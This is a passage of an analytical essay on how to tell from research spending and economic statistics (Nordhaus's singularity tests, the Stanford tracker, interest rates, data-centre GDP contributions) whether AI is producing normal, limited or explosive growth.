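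OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $50 a day in April to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend that much on the agents unless it found them valuable.

Research spending is another way to check the feedback loop. Under further assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues calculate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ as the share of research spending used to run AI for research, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. Even with the higher factor, AI would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. Assuming 3,000 researchers, $600 each every day of the year comes to about $660 million, or around 3% of the $19.2 billion that OpenAI spent on research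 and development in 2025. The chart may miss the heaviest users and any agents that run without a particular researcher, but the true share would have to be many times higher to reach half. This share is worth tracking because it could rise quickly, and developers could publish it without revealing how their models work.

### One system in many fields, with uneven results

Muireall gives two indicators for generality. Very uneven progress across fields strengthens 2A, while a single general system whose upgrades improve many fields together weakens it. Both have partly happened. The same few models now serve programmers, mathematicians and office workers, so an upgrade reaches all of them at once. But the benefits still differ widely, even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often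 fail at complex debugging.

They expect an acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check easily, such as software, mathematics and games. That could speed up the search for better algorithms without much effect on the wider economy. The acceleration could also fade. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

When fields depend on one another, uneven speed-ups limit overall progress. Suppose a product needs equal amounts of work from four fields. If AI makes three of them ten times faster and leaves the fourth unchanged, the product takes (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1)/4 = 0.325 of the old time, a speed-up of 3.1. Making all four fields just over three times faster would have the same effect. The average of the uneven speed-ups is 7.75, which overstates the gain.

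A test of generality should therefore look at the kind of work that AI speeds up least. A forecaster could choose ten kinds of work in advance, including at least three where checking the result takes weeks or requires a physical test, and record how much faster each becomes with AI. If all ten are at least twice as fast by the end of 2029, without any loss of quality, 2A is weak. If seven are ten times faster and the other three have hardly changed, 2A is still strong.

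## Reading the economic statistics

If AI made most kinds of work faster, national statistics would eventually show it, but it would be hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that moves the economy.

### When information can replace other inputs

The best-known tests for runaway growth come from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, a lower bar than Davidson's 30%. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet economic growth stayed ordinary. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials, which computers have not made much cheaper.

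Whether better computing can raise growth without limit therefore depends on how well information can replace those other inputs, or their elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If information capital $X$ (computers and software) and labour $L$ have equal weight, output $Y$ is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{q}+\tfrac12 L^{q}\right)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows what happens if $X$ grows a thousandfold while $L$ stays the same. Capital starts with half of all income.

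| | $\sigma$ = 0.8 | $\sigma$ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 8.3 times | 96 times |
| Highest output that more $X$ could ever produce | 16 times | No limit |
| Capital's share of income | 15% | 80% |

When $\sigma$ is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and most income goes to workers. When $\sigma$ is above one, producers can keep replacing labour with information, and most income goes to the owners of capital.

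Nordhaus then lets the economy save part of its output and invest it in more capital. If $A$ is the productivity of capital, $K$ its quantity and $\alpha$ its share of income, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y=\alpha\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

With $\sigma$ below one, $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows no faster than labour. With $\sigma$ above one, $\alpha$ approaches one and slow growth in labour no longer holds back output. Higher output funds more capital, each unit of capital produces more than before, and the growth rate keeps rising. In Nordhaus's simulation, $\sigma$ is 1.25, labour is constant and the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years, even though the pace of innovation never changes. Wages also grow ever faster, although workers' share of income falls almost to zero.

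Growth could also rise, though not to a singularity, if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. This isn't happening. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found that shifts in spending had slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Nordhaus's six tests

| What an approaching singularity should produce | What Nordhaus found for the US | Result |
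|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour ($\sigma$ above one) | $\sigma$ is close to one, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, and by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It had risen by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
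| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share was rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures miss gains from information technology, which then appear as fast productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration in other industries | Negative |

Even the two positive results pointed to a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would get there around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

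The journal article, Nordhaus (2021), has six tests. A 2015 draft also had six, but it used the price of capital goods and the growth of wages instead of substitution and mismeasurement. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reported that four of the 2015 predictions had the wrong sign. Both lists have only two positive results, so the change didn't affect the conclusion.

One commenter in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. A more specific weakness is that the projections assume AI won't change $\sigma$, which Nordhaus acknowledges need not stay constant. An AI system that took over work only people can do today would raise $\sigma$, and a trend line from before such a system existed would not predict the increase.

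### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs an updated version of Nordhaus's tests. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the original six: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped the test of substitution between capital and labour and the test for productivity growth that official accounts miss, because it had no timely, regular data for either. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because an approaching singularity could move the ratio in either direction. Companies might build a lot of capital before automation raises output much, raising the ratio, but later each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equations support dropping the ratio, because once output is proportional to $A \times K$, $K/Y$ falls as $A$ rises, or levels off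 if statisticians adjust capital for quality.

The lab added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. It also added the *network-adjusted private capital share*, which measures how much of a product's price goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a $100 device contains $60 of parts. If the parts makers and their suppliers pay 70% of that to capital, and the device maker pays half of the remaining $40 to capital, capital receives $42 + $20 = $62, or 62% of the price. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything that goes into it, without human labour. The lab tracks this share in electronics and in whichever industry has the highest share.

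The update of 1 July 2026 rated the twelve indicators as follows.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and primary energy use; both network-adjusted capital shares |
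| Contradictory | None |

Overall, the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The measures closest to growth are all rated neutral, and the two rated strong track the makeup of income or capital.

### How the ratings work

1. Turn each indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. Convert each share $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper or lower limit.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, to 2019. The model lets a departure from the trend persist for a while, as booms and slumps do.
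3. Use the fitted model to simulate an artificial history, then fit the model again to that history. Many repetitions show how uncertain the trend is.
4. Simulate the years after 2019 from each refitted model, but hold the trend flat from 2010 onwards.
5. Compare the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated one-year averages.
6. Rate the evidence as strong at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild from the 80th to the 95th, contradictory at or below the 20th, and neutral in between.

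If nothing had changed since 2010, an average of 2.4 of the twelve indicators (20%) would land above the 80th percentile by chance. The actual number is six. If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more by chance would be about 2%, which looks like good evidence of change.

But the indicators aren't independent. Software appears in two of them, electricity is part of energy use, and a single boom can raise both output and productivity. Correlation leaves the average at 2.4 but makes extreme totals more likely. If the twelve indicators formed four independent groups of three, and the indicators in each group always moved together, the probability of a total of six or more would be 18%.

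The flat trend is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a recent effect of AI. Suppose capital's share of income had risen by 0.3 points a year before 2010 and continued at that pace. If the standard deviation around its trend is about 1.5 points, the 95th percentile lies about 2.5 points above the flat trend. The share would cross that threshold in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Both strong ratings seem to fit this pattern, since the lab describes each series in its notes as continuing its historical upward trend.

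The lab chose the flat trend deliberately, so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence and a series that was falling before 2019 would not earn a good rating merely by falling more slowly. That is reasonable for testing whether the economy has been moving towards Nordhaus's singularity for decades. To find out whether AI has sped up that movement, a forecaster should also compare each series with its old trend extended to the present. Without the two strong ratings, four of the ten indicators would remain above the 80th percentile. Even if the indicators were independent, at least four would exceed it by chance about 12% of the time.

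### What interest rates can reveal

The tracker's mild rating for interest rates is potentially the earliest warning, because interest rates depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise long before transformative AI arrived. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. A common approximation is

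$$r\approx\rho+p+\gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The remaining term, $p$, is the annual probability of an event after which savings no longer matter. If $\rho+p$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate from 3% to 11%.

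In 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, an academic version of the argument from later that year, also found that countries with higher actual or expected growth tended to have higher real rates.

One objection to using interest rates as an indicator is that growth can make future money more valuable. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the existing ones. If a dollar will buy a cure that doesn't exist today, people may want to save more, and rates could fall.

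Uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, so the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption. If everyone's consumption is certain to double, an extra dollar in the future is worth 1/2² = 0.25 dollars today. If people instead have an equal chance of consuming five times as much or half as much, consumption rises more on average, but the extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1/25 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.02 dollars today. People who fear losing their jobs to AI would therefore have a strong reason to save, even if they expected the average person to become much richer.

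Higher interest rates could also reflect competition to own AI rather than faster growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. In the main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 15 release events for major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and found that US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around them. In the paper's economic model, this fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, became less worried about extinction, or both. The model also implies that bond prices can't be used to distinguish fear of extinction from hope of unlimited abundance, because savings would be worthless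 to their owners in both cases.

I would not put much weight on the measured fall, because 15 events is a small sample and other news could have moved yields.

The statistical significance of the result for long-term bonds also depends on treating release dates as random. The tracker's ten-year rate covers too short a period to test the original argument, which concerned 30 to 50 years. Government borrowing and the cost of building data centres can raise both ten-year and 30-year real rates, so a rise in 30-year rates while ten-year rates stayed flat would be more informative.

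### Two readings of 2.7%

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7% and sees it as an early sign of gains from AI, but the lab's tracker rates labour productivity as neutral.

Both readings can be right because they use different comparisons. The figure is high compared with the previous decade, but the tracker uses a range based on how much growth has varied since the late 1990s. For example, if the flat trend were 1.8% and one-year growth usually varied by 1.2 points, the 80th percentile would be 2.8%. Growth of 2.7% would then be neutral, and only growth above about 3.8% would be strong evidence. The tracker's latest one-year average may also cover different months from Brynjolfsson's figure.

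In the late 1990s, digital technology nearly doubled US productivity growth to 2.5%, according to Basis Point Insight's *Measuring AI’s Economic Impact*. That was a large gain, but it was still normal growth, and Nordhaus's figures show that total factor productivity grew slowly afterwards. One year at 2.7% therefore fits normal growth well. Output per hour can also rise because companies are hiring cautiously, whether or not they use AI.

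### Growth from building AI

AI can raise GDP both when companies build data centres and when people use what the data centres produce. Only the growth from that use can show that AI makes the economy more productive.

Spending on data centres raises US GDP by less than the headline spending figures, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that pays for imports, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $80, so GDP rises by only $20.

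*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) makes this correction for the first three quarters of 2025. It counts all investment in computers, related equipment and software, because the national accounts have no separate category for AI.

| 2025 | US GDP growth, annualised | Contribution of technology investment, net of imports | Contribution of consumer spending |
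|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second quarter | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third quarter | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

Before the correction, the first-quarter contribution was more than one percentage point. Carpinelli and her co-authors put the corrected contribution at around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, though dividing the totals in the table gives about 15%. Both figures are far below the 92% of growth in demand that the economist Jason Furman attributed to the same kinds of investment in the first half of the year. The corrected figure may be somewhat low because official statistics can miss some purchases of AI servers.

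The contribution also depends on how much investment *changes*. Suppose data-centre investment rises by $200 billion in a $30 trillion economy, and half of the money goes on imports. This adds about 0.33 percentage points to GDP growth that year. If investment then stays at its new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. The four largest technology companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, so the contribution may have grown since these figures. But investment can't keep rising at that rate unless somebody pays to use the data centres.

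### Growth from using AI

Some uses of AI enter GDP directly. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, a foreign company's use of a US data centre counts as an export, and computing for a training run can count as investment in research. But a carmaker's subscription is a cost of making cars, so it adds to GDP only if the carmaker produces more or better cars, or makes them with fewer other inputs.

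Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment has. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and cloud companies rent one out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a rack in constant use would pay for itself in five and a half to eight and a half months, though the researchers give a more cautious estimate of about a year. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so actual prices may differ.

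The weakest step is their assumption that a large share of these services goes directly to final users. They know of no data on this. If most of the revenue comes from businesses, as with the carmaker, the effect on GDP will depend on how much those businesses gain.

Data on value added by industry give some support to their view. Technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of all growth in that half-year. However, these industries do much work unrelated to AI, and the largest contribution among them came from computer systems design.

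Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work is rising towards 50% in two surveys but falling in a third. US companies use AI more than companies in the other countries surveyed, but they expect little further increase. British, German and Australian companies expect to catch up. If US companies are right, their future gains will have to come from using AI for more of their work.

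A count of users can't show how deeply companies use AI, because a company that drafts a few emails with it counts the same as one that has reorganised around it. Effects on earnings should be more informative, but they have been weak so far. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37% while the use of agents spread. But real gains may not show up in profits. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, output per hour would rise, but profits might not, because competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

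### What each outcome would look like

The ranges below are rough judgements about five-year averages for the US in the early 2030s.

| Statistic | Normal growth | Limited transformation | Explosive growth | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1 to 2.5% a year | 2.5 to 6% | Above 6% and rising | About 2.7% in 2025 |
| Rise in capital's share of income | Under 0.5 points a year | 0.3 to 1 point | Over 1 point | Old upward trend continues |
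| Ten-year real interest rate | Under 3% | 2 to 5% | Above 5% | Somewhat high |
| Technology investment's contribution to growth, net of imports | Under 0.5 points, with slumps | 0.4 to 1 point | Over 1 point and rising | 0.2 to 0.6 points in the first three quarters of 2025 |
| Growth in electricity generation | Under 3% a year | 2 to 6% | Above 6% and rising | Slightly above average |
| Companies reporting an effect of AI on profit | Under 60% | 50 to 90% | Nearly all | 37% |

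Most of the latest readings fit normal growth, and several are close to the boundary with limited transformation. They are weak evidence about whether growth will be explosive in the 2030s, because the early years of explosive growth could produce the same readings.

Limited transformation is the hardest outcome to recognise early, since it resembles a strong technology boom at first and the start of explosive growth later. Ordinary variation in growth makes this worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points in average growth, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a forecaster needs roughly

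$$n=\left(\frac{2.49\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

years of data, where $s$ is the usual variation from year to year. Suppose $s$ is 1.2 points, and AI adds 0.7 points a year under strong normal growth and 1.5 under limited transformation. Telling the two apart would take about 14 years. An eight-point jump would be obvious within a year.

Comparing industries could shorten the wait, because recessions and interest rates affect many industries at once, so their effects partly cancel out in the comparison. A forecaster could rank industries by their use of AI in 2026 and check whether productivity from 2026 to 2030 grows at least 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter. The forecaster must rank the industries before looking at the productivity data, and should also exclude companies that make chips or run data centres, since their output would rise during the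 build-out whether or not their customers gained anything.

Suppose the probability of such a gap is 10% under normal growth, 40% under limited transformation and 60% under explosive growth. A forecaster who started with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% for these three outcomes would move to 18%, 50% and 32% after finding the gap, or to 63%, 29% and 8% after not finding it.
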